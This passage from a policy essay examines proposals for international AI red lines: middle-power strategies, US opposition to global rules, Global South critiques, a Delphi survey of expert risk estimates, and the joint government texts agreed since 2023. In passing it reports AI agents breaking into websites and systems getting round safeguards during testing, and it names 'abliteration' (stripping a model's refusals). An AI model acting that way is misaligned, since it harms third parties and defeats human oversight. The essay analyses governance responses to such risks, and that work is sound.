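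Iradukunda also suggests how countries with little power over developers could make use of some of the EU's power. Such a country could keep a database of serious incidents, sort them into the harm categories the code already uses, and share the database with the European AI Office. The Office can demand information from a developer, test its model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. But the Office decides whether to act, and it has too few resources for its mandate, so companies may end up leading the implementation of the code.

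### Leicht's case for governing deployment

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht accepts much of the economic argument. He concedes that if a company can enter a vital market only by changing how it develops its models, a rule about market entry is in effect a rule about development. But he objects on political grounds, because he expects American developers to enlist their government to get around a European requirement as soon as it becomes a real burden.

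He thinks the data protection law succeeded because mid-level officials developed it before most politicians were paying attention. AI is now too prominent for that. The US government watches closely for foreign rules that bind American companies, and European governments fear retaliation. He is even more doubtful about red lines at the UN, which he thinks has no real power over an issue when a major country objects.

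Leicht also argues that the attempt does harm. Campaigners who say openly that they want to constrain the United States from outside make it easier for American opponents to dismiss safety rules as foreign. They also lose influence at home, because they are asking governments to use scarce leverage for the whole world's benefit.

He would rather see middle powers (fairly advanced economies without a frontier developer) govern how people and companies use AI within their borders. These countries should invest in defences against misuse, because criminals and terrorists will target their rich populations, and prepare for income to move from their workers to American AI companies that they cannot easily tax. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) makes a related argument that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

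This is a strong argument about where a small or medium-sized government should spend its effort. Leicht's forecast that developers will resist European rules is less certain than when he published it in January 2026. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora point out that by September, several leading chief executives were publicly asking for slower development. They may still resist EU rules, and nobody will know how developers respond until the EU tries to enforce a requirement that costs them a lot of money.

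The larger weakness is that a country can regulate how its hospitals use a chatbot but has no control over an agent that breaks out of a test abroad.

### Preparing for a crisis

Chatham House shares Leicht's pessimism about binding agreements today, for two reasons that better wording would not resolve. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home whenever it chooses, so it gains nothing by binding itself abroad. China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

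A crisis might push governments to agree. After an AI system has frozen financial markets or escaped control, governments have less time to stall, opponents find it harder to veto a response, and doing nothing becomes the more harmful option. Chatham House cites Chernobyl, which led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which produced the Financial Stability Board and new rules for banks. It also warns, citing the disjointed response to COVID-19, that a crisis does not guarantee good rules.

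It therefore recommends that governments prepare by drafting treaties that they could adopt quickly and that contain "pre-agreed 'red lines'". Governments should also give AI safety institutes formal powers to respond in an emergency, develop procedures for shutting down models, and define in advance the conditions that would trigger these powers.

This last recommendation brings back most of the work that supporters of a short list want to do first. The main difference is that governments would not have to bind themselves until after the crisis.

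The theory is hard to test, because whenever an incident fails to produce a treaty, supporters can say the incident was not bad enough. The events of 2026 offer a partial test. OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and other developers reported similar incidents, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. In September the United States and China agreed to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Two months later Trump was still promising to block global regulation.

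Preparing for a crisis makes sense when the crisis is a banking failure, because governments can repair the banking system and then regulate it. It helps much less with the irreversible harms that worry supporters of a short list, because the treaty would come after the harm was done.

### The American case for national limits

At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He said that Americans had invented the technology and that it was bringing extraordinary prosperity to people around the world, so nobody should destroy its potential. He has warned on other occasions that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China.

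He also said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He disagrees with supporters of red lines about who should manage those elements.

The United States had already rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies, while China was proposing a new one, according to a November 2025 Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Chatham House reads the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as an attempt to shield the industry from hard regulation, and cites a December 2025 executive order as part of Trump's effort to stop US states from regulating AI.

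The US government has turned to voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to press reports at the time, its four steps include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. The administration prefers companies to regulate themselves, and federal rules are unlikely during Trump's term, according to Journal du Net's *Donald Trump rejette toute réglementation mondialiste de l'IA* (2026).

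The Biden White House tried a similar approach in July 2023, when it obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies. Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) reported experts' warnings that the agreement lacked enforcement. External auditors would improve on companies' own assurances if they were independent and could publish their findings. If the auditors of all six companies also began to use the same tests, the accord would be a good example of Hodes's convergence through practice, even though the president who signed it opposes common rules. However, a company that left the accord would risk little more than embarrassment.

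A national government already has courts, inspectors and the power to fine, which it can use to enforce limits on AI, while a new treaty body would start with none of these. Its legislature can correct a bad definition without asking a hundred other countries, which is useful while tests of dangerous capabilities are still changing. Voters can also remove the people who wrote the rule. Leicht similarly says that Americans would rightly take offence at campaigners who tried to regulate American business by sneaking past the electorate.

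These points support national rules, but the administration uses them mainly to oppose international ones. If it believes each country should set its own limits, it should presumably set some. Instead, it discourages federal rules and tries to block state ones, which leaves the limits largely to the companies.

### When the harm crosses a border

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on the eve of Trump's speech that the lack of global governance on AI posed an "enormous risk". The incident in Australia may be a small example of this risk. The agents belonged to an American company, and Australia had no power to license the company or inspect its safeguards beforehand.

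Less dramatic harms can also cross borders. Schwab and colleagues point out that a developer's decisions during training and safety tuning determine whether its model can generate sexual images of children, but people may then produce the images wherever the model is available. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora cite a warning from Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, about financial institutions that depend on the same few models and cloud providers. An attacker who exploited one weakness could quickly cause damage in many countries.

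A defender of national limits can reply that only two countries build most of the leading models. If the United States and China each controlled their own developers, people in Australia would be safer without any treaty. Suppose each country has a 10 per cent yearly chance of letting a catastrophic system loose, and that the two chances are independent. The combined risk is:

- Neither country acts: 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent
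- One country cuts its own chance to 1 per cent: 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = about 11 per cent
- Both cut their chances to 1 per cent: 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = about 2 per cent

One country acting alone removes more than two-fifths of the danger, so national limits are useful even without a treaty. The remaining risk is 11 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the other country.

The calculation assumes that the other country's risk stays the same. If strict rules drove risky development abroad and raised the other country's risk to 18 per cent, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.82, or about 19 per cent again. National limits reduce a shared danger only if the dangerous work stops instead of moving. The work might not move, because developers need chips, power and skilled staff, and cannot easily take all of these with them.

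Another argument for acting without a global agreement is that countries can defend themselves. Leicht regards the spread of harmful capabilities as more or less inevitable and wants middle powers to develop protective technology faster. This approach works best for harms a country can absorb and repair, such as fraud or an attack on a hospital's computers. It is less convincing for a contagious disease, where one country's weak defences endanger its neighbours, or for an AI system that nobody can shut down. Still, even a government that expects a treaty next year would be wise to pay for defences.

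Some countries would also gain more than others from the sovereigntist position. The United States and China can set limits on the developers within their borders. Chatham House warns that a country that aligns with either power may have to accept that power's standards, regulations and values even where its own public disagrees. According to podcast host Tom Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, Leicht advises such countries to ask what will stay scarce once intelligence is abundant. Reed calls this an imperfect fix because the United States would still have more leverage.

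## The case that the short list leaves out other grave harms

Countries with little leverage over frontier developers object to what goes on the list as well as to who enforces it. Critics, many of them in Africa, Asia and Latin America, say the five lines from Beijing reflect the worries of a few rich and powerful states. They rarely deny that an engineered pandemic would be terrible, but they argue that a system could stay within all five lines and still deprive people of jobs, welfare payments or legal rights.

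The criticism applies to some lists more than others. The Global Call's ten examples include social scoring and mass surveillance, but the six domains that the organisers say came up at every workshop include neither.

### Harm that begins after release

Liz Orembo, of the think tank Research ICT Africa and the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive its testers or assist with a weapon. Deployment risks arise when a particular institution uses the system on particular people. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of loans, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse, and an automated welfare system with no appeal.

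A model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still cause these harms, because the tests don't cover the places where it is used, such as a welfare office. Language is the simplest example. Orembo cites a preliminary report by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which highlighted machine translations that rendered antibiotics as insecticides. Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission has complained that evaluators test most models only in English, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*.

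Some invented figures show how a test can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a medical translation model makes a dangerous mistake in 0.1 per cent of English instructions, and in 5 per cent of those in a language its developer barely tested. If 98 per cent of the test questions are in English and the rest in the other language, the overall error rate is:

- 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% = about 0.2%

A clinic that works only in the second language would see about 25 times as many dangerous mistakes as the published score suggests.

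Failures also do more damage where nobody can act on them. Orembo argues that much safety policy assumes that countries have working courts, a data protection authority with real powers, and a press that exposes mistakes. A transparency report is useful in a country where a journalist can read it and a judge can order a remedy, but it may have no effect elsewhere.

This is persuasive, but most of the measures it supports aren't prohibitions. Bad medical translation, for example, doesn't need a treaty to forbid it. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute, run through the African Union because few of the continent's 54 countries could build one alone. It could test imported systems in African languages and conditions. The Beijing list doesn't prevent anyone from setting up such an institute, but she worries that governments will coordinate around a definition of safety that gives them no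 reason to do so.

### Who writes the list

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, trace the problem to unequal access to money, computing power and decision-making. "Global Majority" is their term for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation and whose people have been treated as ethnic minorities. They want these countries to help create agreements from the start, instead of joining meetings as peripheral participants or signing texts that others have drafted.

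Their best evidence of different priorities is the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024. It groups risks under four headings:

- environmental: electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that threaten water supplies
- system-level: bias, discrimination and failures of data protection
- structural: unemployment, unequal access to AI, gender inequality and intellectual property
- risks to African values: misinformation, damage to democracy and human rights, and the loss of indigenous knowledge and cultural identity

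Hardly any of this overlaps with the Beijing statement. The comparison is a little unfair, since the scientists in Beijing were drafting prohibitions and the African Union was drafting a development plan. Still, the strategy is a reasonable guide to what an African delegation will want to discuss.

Delegates from developing countries made this complaint at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. In Orembo's account, a delegate from Pakistan said that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister added that the evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure. Although China is one of the two countries that build most of the leading models, it has also opposed rules made by a small number of countries, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*, a summary of a Security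 Council debate.

Exclusion from negotiations doesn't fully explain why Global Majority countries are missing from AI agreements. Five Latin American countries took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, yet Okolo and Raji found that no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025.

The wider diplomatic agenda covers more than safety. According to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Geneva Dialogue had four themes: safety, AI's opportunities, gaps in access and capacity, and human rights. CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* describes a similar shift at the international AI summits, from safety in 2023 to investment in Paris in 2025 and voices from the Global South in India in 2026. The 2027 summit in Switzerland looks likely to return to safety and security. The criticism therefore applies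 more strongly to red-line lists and the institutes that test frontier models than to AI diplomacy as a whole.

### When missing out is the danger

Governments in the developing world often fear having too little AI. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg that civil society groups and many Western governments first treated AI mainly as a human rights issue, while some developing countries wanted to discuss how it could speed up development. The global recession and then COVID-19 had slowed their progress, and they saw AI as a chance to catch up. Most still take a development-oriented approach, according to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026).

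Dwan helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, the UN's framework for digital cooperation. She recalls that some developing countries asked whether "safety" was a way to prevent access, and suspected that this was another nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a capability ban that kept a model from vaccine researchers would hurt a laboratory in Dakar more than one in Boston, which would have more alternatives. Many people are already far from using AI at all. Okolo and Raji put internet penetration at 37 per cent in Africa, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. António Guterres has called for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing power, and warned that without investment many countries would be "logged out of the AI age" (Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*).

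But more access could also bring more of the harms that Orembo describes. According to Global Issues' *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South* (2025), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI that replaces labour is a greater threat to workers in developing countries, where capital is often scarce and labour is abundant and cheap. A government that gets cheap access to AI may also use it to automate welfare decisions before setting up an appeals office. Some people who speak for the Global South may therefore ask for faster adoption, while others ask for more safeguards first.

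Some of them also want more attention to security. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that investing in safety supports long-term development, although Perlo works for CeSIA, which helps to run the Global Call. Dwan herself sees a growing consensus on the need to discuss safety and risk management, which she describes as very new. Poorer countries have an interest in safety because an engineered disease would probably kill the most people where there are the fewest hospitals.

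### Red lines drawn from human rights law

Some critics want more prohibitions. *Drawing the Line* (2026), published by the civil-society organisation Global Partners Digital just before the Geneva Dialogue, calls for bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems designed to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. It argues that all of these undermine human agency, meaning people's ability to exercise control, judgement and responsibility over the technology they encounter.

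The argument goes like this:

1. Human rights law already requires states and companies to respect rights such as privacy, freedom of expression and equality.
2. Any restriction on those rights has to be lawful, necessary and proportionate.
3. Better design or oversight can reduce some harms, but other harms are inherent in a system's purpose.
4. Where the harm is inherent, no safeguard is sufficient, so governments should prohibit the system or the use.

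If this is right, governments need only apply what they have already accepted. This is a clever answer to the objection that a list based on rights would take decades to negotiate. But it overstates companies' existing obligations, because human rights treaties bind states and apply to companies mostly through national law.

The last two steps are harder. A court that tests for proportionality weighs each case, whereas a red line applies in all circumstances, so Global Partners Digital has to show that no use of the banned system could pass that test. That is plausible for social scoring. It is harder to show for predictive policing, which covers software that marks out a named person as a future offender but also software that sends extra patrols to a street with many burglaries, and a judge might well allow the second use.

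The same reasoning limits how far the list can grow. Mistranslating a prescription is an unintended error, and unemployment is usually a side effect of a product that works well. By Global Partners Digital's own test, such harms call for better design and oversight. A ban on "AI that increases inequality" would also fail the clarity test that Stuart Russell and his co-authors set for red lines, because hardly any developer of useful technology could be sure of complying.

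The Beijing statement's line on power-seeking applies only to AI systems that increase their own power. A company or a general who used obedient AI systems to take over a country would not cross it. Yet Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statement, warned the Security Council about bioweapons, cyberattacks, and political or military power falling to a few actors (CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*).

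### Whether a longer list could still be signed

Supporters of a short list have a practical reply, which is that every extra line gives somebody a reason not to sign. Suppose that 20 governments must all accept every line, that each has a 98 per cent chance of accepting any one of them, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all of them sign is:

- A list of one line: 0.98²⁰ = about 67 per cent
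- A list of five lines: 0.98¹⁰⁰ = about 13 per cent

Adding a more contentious line is much worse. If each government had only an 80 per cent chance of accepting it, the chance that all 20 would do so is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. Someone who cares deeply about predictive policing might still prefer to leave it off the list, because including it could prevent a global ban on AI-designed pathogens without helping the people whom the police are watching.

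Critics of the short list also have reason to keep security in any agreement. Before the UN's Dialogue, Komaitis (2026) warned in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* that leaving security out would make the meeting largely irrelevant, because military uses, cyber resilience and the security of frontier models are central to how governments now understand AI. A hundred countries might sign a text that covered only welfare and translation, but the two whose developers matter most might not.

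The critics can answer that the calculation counts each line only as a cost. In a negotiation, an extra item may be the reason that somebody signs. Suppose a ban on weapons assistance is worth 5 to a rich country with a frontier developer. An importing country expects a net loss of 1 from it, because the controls will make advanced models slower to arrive and more expensive. Now add a fund for computing power and training that costs the rich country 1 and is worth 3 to the importer:

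| | Rich country | Importing country |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons ban alone | +5 | −1 |
| Weapons ban and fund | +4 | +2 |

The importer refuses the short text but signs the longer one, and the rich country still does well. If developing countries see safety as a way to block access, as Dwan recalls, a promise of access could make a weapons ban easier to agree on.

This works for things that money can buy. It is much less promising for a ban on something that a signatory's own police do every day, since a $3 billion fund is unlikely to change that government's mind. So the critics have a stronger case for bringing exclusion and capacity into the same negotiation than for adding contested prohibitions to the same list. Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* makes a similar argument, that affected communities should help define the risks while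 governments also hold serious talks about catastrophe.

### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

Expert estimates can help show whether the short list leaves out harms of comparable size. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries to consider 24 risks over the five years to September 2030.

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times. After each round, participants see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

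For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as now, then assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy.

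If current practices continue, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigation, five were still above 10 per cent, and all 24 were at 5 per cent or more. These are the five risks they judged most severe on current practices:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, current practices (95% interval) | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
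| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 10% or less |

The severity scores differ by only 0.05 points from the top of the table to the bottom, and the interval for power centralization overlaps heavily with the one for weapons and cyberattacks. On these figures, greater severity can't justify listing weapons but leaving out concentrated power. Supporters of the short list would have to argue instead that weapons are easier to prohibit, or that their harm is harder to reverse.

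With mitigation, environmental harm was also at 12 per cent, and inequality and unemployment at 11 per cent. AI misalignment, where a system acts against human goals or values, fell to 9 per cent. Of the 24 risks, it is the closest to loss of control, which every short list includes.

The researchers suggest that inequality and concentrated power persist because of economic structures that technical safeguards cannot change. The figures support this only modestly, since power centralization retains about 61 per cent of its original chance of catastrophe after mitigation, compared with about 57 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. The description of "pragmatic" efforts was also brief, so each expert could have imagined a different set of policies.

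These findings support the critics, even though 79 per cent of the experts whose region the study records came from Europe and North America, with only two from Africa and three from Latin America. The worry about concentrated power is evidently not confined to poor countries. A simpler explanation for the narrow lists is that someone is already responsible for dealing with cyberattacks and weapons. TechTarget notes in its coverage of the study that these risks fit existing security frameworks, while issues such as bias and labour impacts rarely have a clear owner.

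The panel's results are less informative about the harms that Orembo and Dwan have in mind. "Power centralization" is short for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so one expert may have been thinking of a dictator and another of a country that never gets affordable AI. The study also had too few participants from Africa and Latin America to compare their rankings with everyone else's.

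### How much weight the percentages can bear

A Delphi study can show what informed people believe after reading each other's reasons, and where they still disagree, but it cannot show how often something will happen. Nor do the 18 risks above 10 per cent give the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs, because that depends on how the risks are related. If each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent, if they were independent, and 10 per cent if they always occurred together. The researchers did not ask about this, but they think catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

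The definition of catastrophe also covers very different events. A loss of $100 billion shared among a billion workers is $100 each, which is a real harm to a poor household but hardly comparable to a million deaths. The researchers admit that their categories may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths. A critic who cites the 11 per cent for inequality should say which kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind, but that can't be determined from the figure.

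Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the ranking also compares answers from different groups. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 125 in misalignment. Specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. A gap of three percentage points between environmental harm and misalignment could easily be due to who answered.

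Averages can also hide disagreement. The average is 20 per cent if ten experts all say 20, but also if eight say 5 and two say 80. The researchers set no threshold for consensus on severity and report that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophe is, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and concentrated power. The experts agreed much more about who was exposed. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent met the study's standard for consensus, compared with 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

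Forecasters with good records tend to give extreme events much lower probabilities than specialists do. The researchers cite tournament estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, although one of those tournaments set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, not one million. They also say their own results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. That is a wide margin, since 2 per cent is within a factor of ten of 20 per cent. The panel also finished its work in November 2025, so its members had not seen agents break into real organisations in 2026.

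How the question is put makes a difference too. Besides rating severity, all 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most:

- weapons and cyberattacks: 26.8 per cent of experts
- power centralization: 23.5 per cent
- disinformation and influence: 22.1 per cent
- loss of a shared sense of reality: 21.6 per cent
- dangerous capabilities: 21.6 per cent

If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have scored 12.5 per cent. The leading concern scored about twice that, but nearly three-quarters of the experts left it out of their top three. The categories also overlapped, which split the vote. Helping someone to make a bioweapon could count as either a weapons risk or a dangerous capability, and people worried about false stories had at least three categories to choose from.

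Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth by severity. The experts may have been responding to what they see around them, or to something the severity scale did not measure.

None of this shows how the public would rank the harms. The experts had years of relevant experience and read one another's arguments before settling on an answer, which few poll respondents do. A fair comparison between countries would require asking people everywhere the same question about the same list of harms over the same time span. If a pollster asked Brazilians which harm worried them most and Japanese people which could kill the most people, the two countries would probably appear to disagree even if their citizens held the same views.

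## What governments have agreed on together since 2023

Governments have agreed on at least nine joint texts since November 2023. These texts are a better guide than surveys to which limits governments might accept, because survey answers don't commit anyone to anything. They are mostly about opportunity and cooperation, but they also show which harms governments were willing to name together, and how precisely.

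### Bletchley and Seoul

The first agreement was the Bletchley Declaration, which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed in England in November 2023. The governments wrote that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also listed disinformation, which such models might amplify, and systems that don't do what people intended.

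The agreement covers four fields of harm, but naming a field such as biotechnology does not identify which conduct within it is unacceptable. Governments also have to agree on what conduct to forbid, where to set the threshold, and who checks compliance. The signatories agreed on none of these.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, went further in May 2024 by signing the Seoul Ministerial Statement. They described a severe risk that AI could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. This behaviour is fairly specific, although it leaves out help to a government's own weapons programme. The ministers also described systems that evade human oversight by deceiving people or by copying themselves without explicit approval, similar to those the scientists in Beijing had described two months earlier.

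The ministers did not set thresholds, but they promised to work on them with companies and others, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

A day earlier, sixteen companies had adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. No government has promised anything as strong in a joint text. But each company decides what "intolerable" means, with advice from its home government where appropriate, so one company could set its threshold at fifty deaths and another at a million, and both could keep the promise.

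None of this is legally binding, but the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, from the same month, is a treaty that binds the governments that ratify it. It had 13 signatories by February 2025, including the United States, Britain and the EU, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It covers harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not require governments to apply it to national security.

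The treaty, the only binding text in the group, has no list of banned uses. Each government must assess whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on uses it considers incompatible with those values, but it does not have to set any red lines. Two neighbouring countries could both comply even if one prohibited predictive policing and the other bought the software.

### One sentence on nuclear weapons

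In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the clearest limit that the two countries building most of the leading models have endorsed together, though it is not a treaty. It covers one specific decision and places it under human control. It also hardly needs a threshold, because even a single launch decided by a machine would be unacceptable.

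The agreement still leaves room for argument about what counts as human control. A president who has four minutes to accept or reject an AI system's recommendation is formally in control, but may not be exercising much judgement. The two leaders agreed on the conduct but said nothing about checking compliance, and neither country is likely to let the other inspect its nuclear command systems.

The agreement was probably easy to reach because neither leader had much to gain from handing the decision to AI. A ban on AI-assisted cyberattacks, by contrast, would take away a useful capability.

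### Paris and New Delhi

Ministers had set the Paris summit of February 2025 as their deadline for threshold proposals. The leaders' statement from the summit acknowledged the voluntary commitments made in Seoul but contained no thresholds. Most of it concerned access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration, which are much closer to what critics of the short list want to discuss. It singled out only one kind of misuse, damage to the integrity of information.

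The signatories listed by CNW (2025) include China, India, the EU and the African Union Commission, but not the United States or Britain. Explaining why Britain did not sign, a spokesperson said the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

The United States and Britain rejoined the signatories at the New Delhi summit of February 2026, where more than 80 governments, including China's, endorsed the declaration. It mainly concerned access, skills and economic growth, and on security it referred to voluntary measures by industry. It did not name any weapon, attack or failure of control that governments wanted to prevent, so the signatories did not agree even on a general area of harm.

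The G7's digital ministers made a similar compromise in May 2026, winning United States support for a declaration that acknowledged only "certain risks" and possible misuse "by malicious actors", according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). They also planned to keep discussing how to detect AI-generated media, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*. Of the texts discussed here, the two that the Trump administration has supported are among the vaguest.

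### Talks without a list

The UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 had the widest attendance, with 170 countries. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who co-led its work on safety, wrote that participants found "some common ground" on mechanisms for governing AI. The Dialogue produced a summary by its co-chairs, but no list of harms signed by the governments.

The co-chairs saw a wide range of risks. One of them, Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, warned of propaganda, coercion and developing countries being left behind, as reported in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). A text covering all the participants' concerns would have been very long.

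At the Security Council in September, Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for accurate systems to report and classify them. Governments don't have to act on these proposals, which came from invited speakers.

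The United States and China were negotiating with each other separately. Their officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump and Xi met later that week, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*).

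A channel like this could be very useful. If an American company's agent escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick message could persuade Beijing that it was an accident and not an act of war. But a channel doesn't prohibit anything, and it is less useful if the two governments disagree about what counts as an incident. On the four-part test, it lets the two sides discuss harms before they have agreed which ones to limit.

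### The two calls of autumn 2026

Leaders from 20 countries backed September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They cited AI systems that had got round safeguards during testing, exploited vulnerabilities and broken into real systems. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Almost anyone could sign that sentence because it doesn't specify how much control is enough.

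The leaders were more specific about checking. According to Asianet Newsable, they wanted mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They agreed on the field and proposed who should check, but did not set a threshold.

The Paris Call of 9 November has the same gap. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Britain and France had not signed in September, so the second text gained two important countries. The US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but neither the American nor the Chinese government signed. Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international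 declaration on AI safety and security*. The Dutch list also has nine companies, two more than attended the meeting.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It would pay particular attention to misuse in cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and to risks from autonomy and misalignment, including loss of control. They did not list manipulation among these risks. They also set no threshold, although a common framework might eventually produce one.

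The developers' strongest promise is "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with credible independent evaluation. But if a country has no such standards, its companies have nothing to comply with. Developers also agreed to support outside evaluation where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that lets few outsiders in could reasonably argue that it is already keeping its promise.

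The promise on shutdown is better because developers committed to mechanisms that can stop a model during training and internal use as well as after release. This matters because several of the 2026 incidents happened during tests. But the promise covers only operations "within their control", and a company cannot switch off other people's copies of a model once it has published the weights. The developers also acknowledged the risk of "abliteration" (removing a model's trained refusals) and the importance of addressing it, but did not commit to any particular remedy.

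The signatories saw value in classifying incidents in the same way and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which is much weaker than a duty to report incidents.

Even the wording varies between official copies. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both list verification among the results that governments urgently need. The same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it, and that copy lists only six governments. Canada probably published an earlier draft, so the difference may not reflect a real disagreement. Still, a signatory should be able to say whether it agreed to verification.

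Red-lines campaigners at CeSIA complained that the text had no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau made the same objection in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. He did not object to the contents, but thought they would never work without regulators to follow up.

### The texts compared

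The table shows which harms each text names and how far the agreement goes. It leaves out the Geneva Dialogue and the US–China channel, which set up discussions without producing a joint list of harms.

| Text | Cyberattacks | Biological or chemical weapons | Manipulation or disinformation | Loss of control | US or China signed? | Where agreement stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
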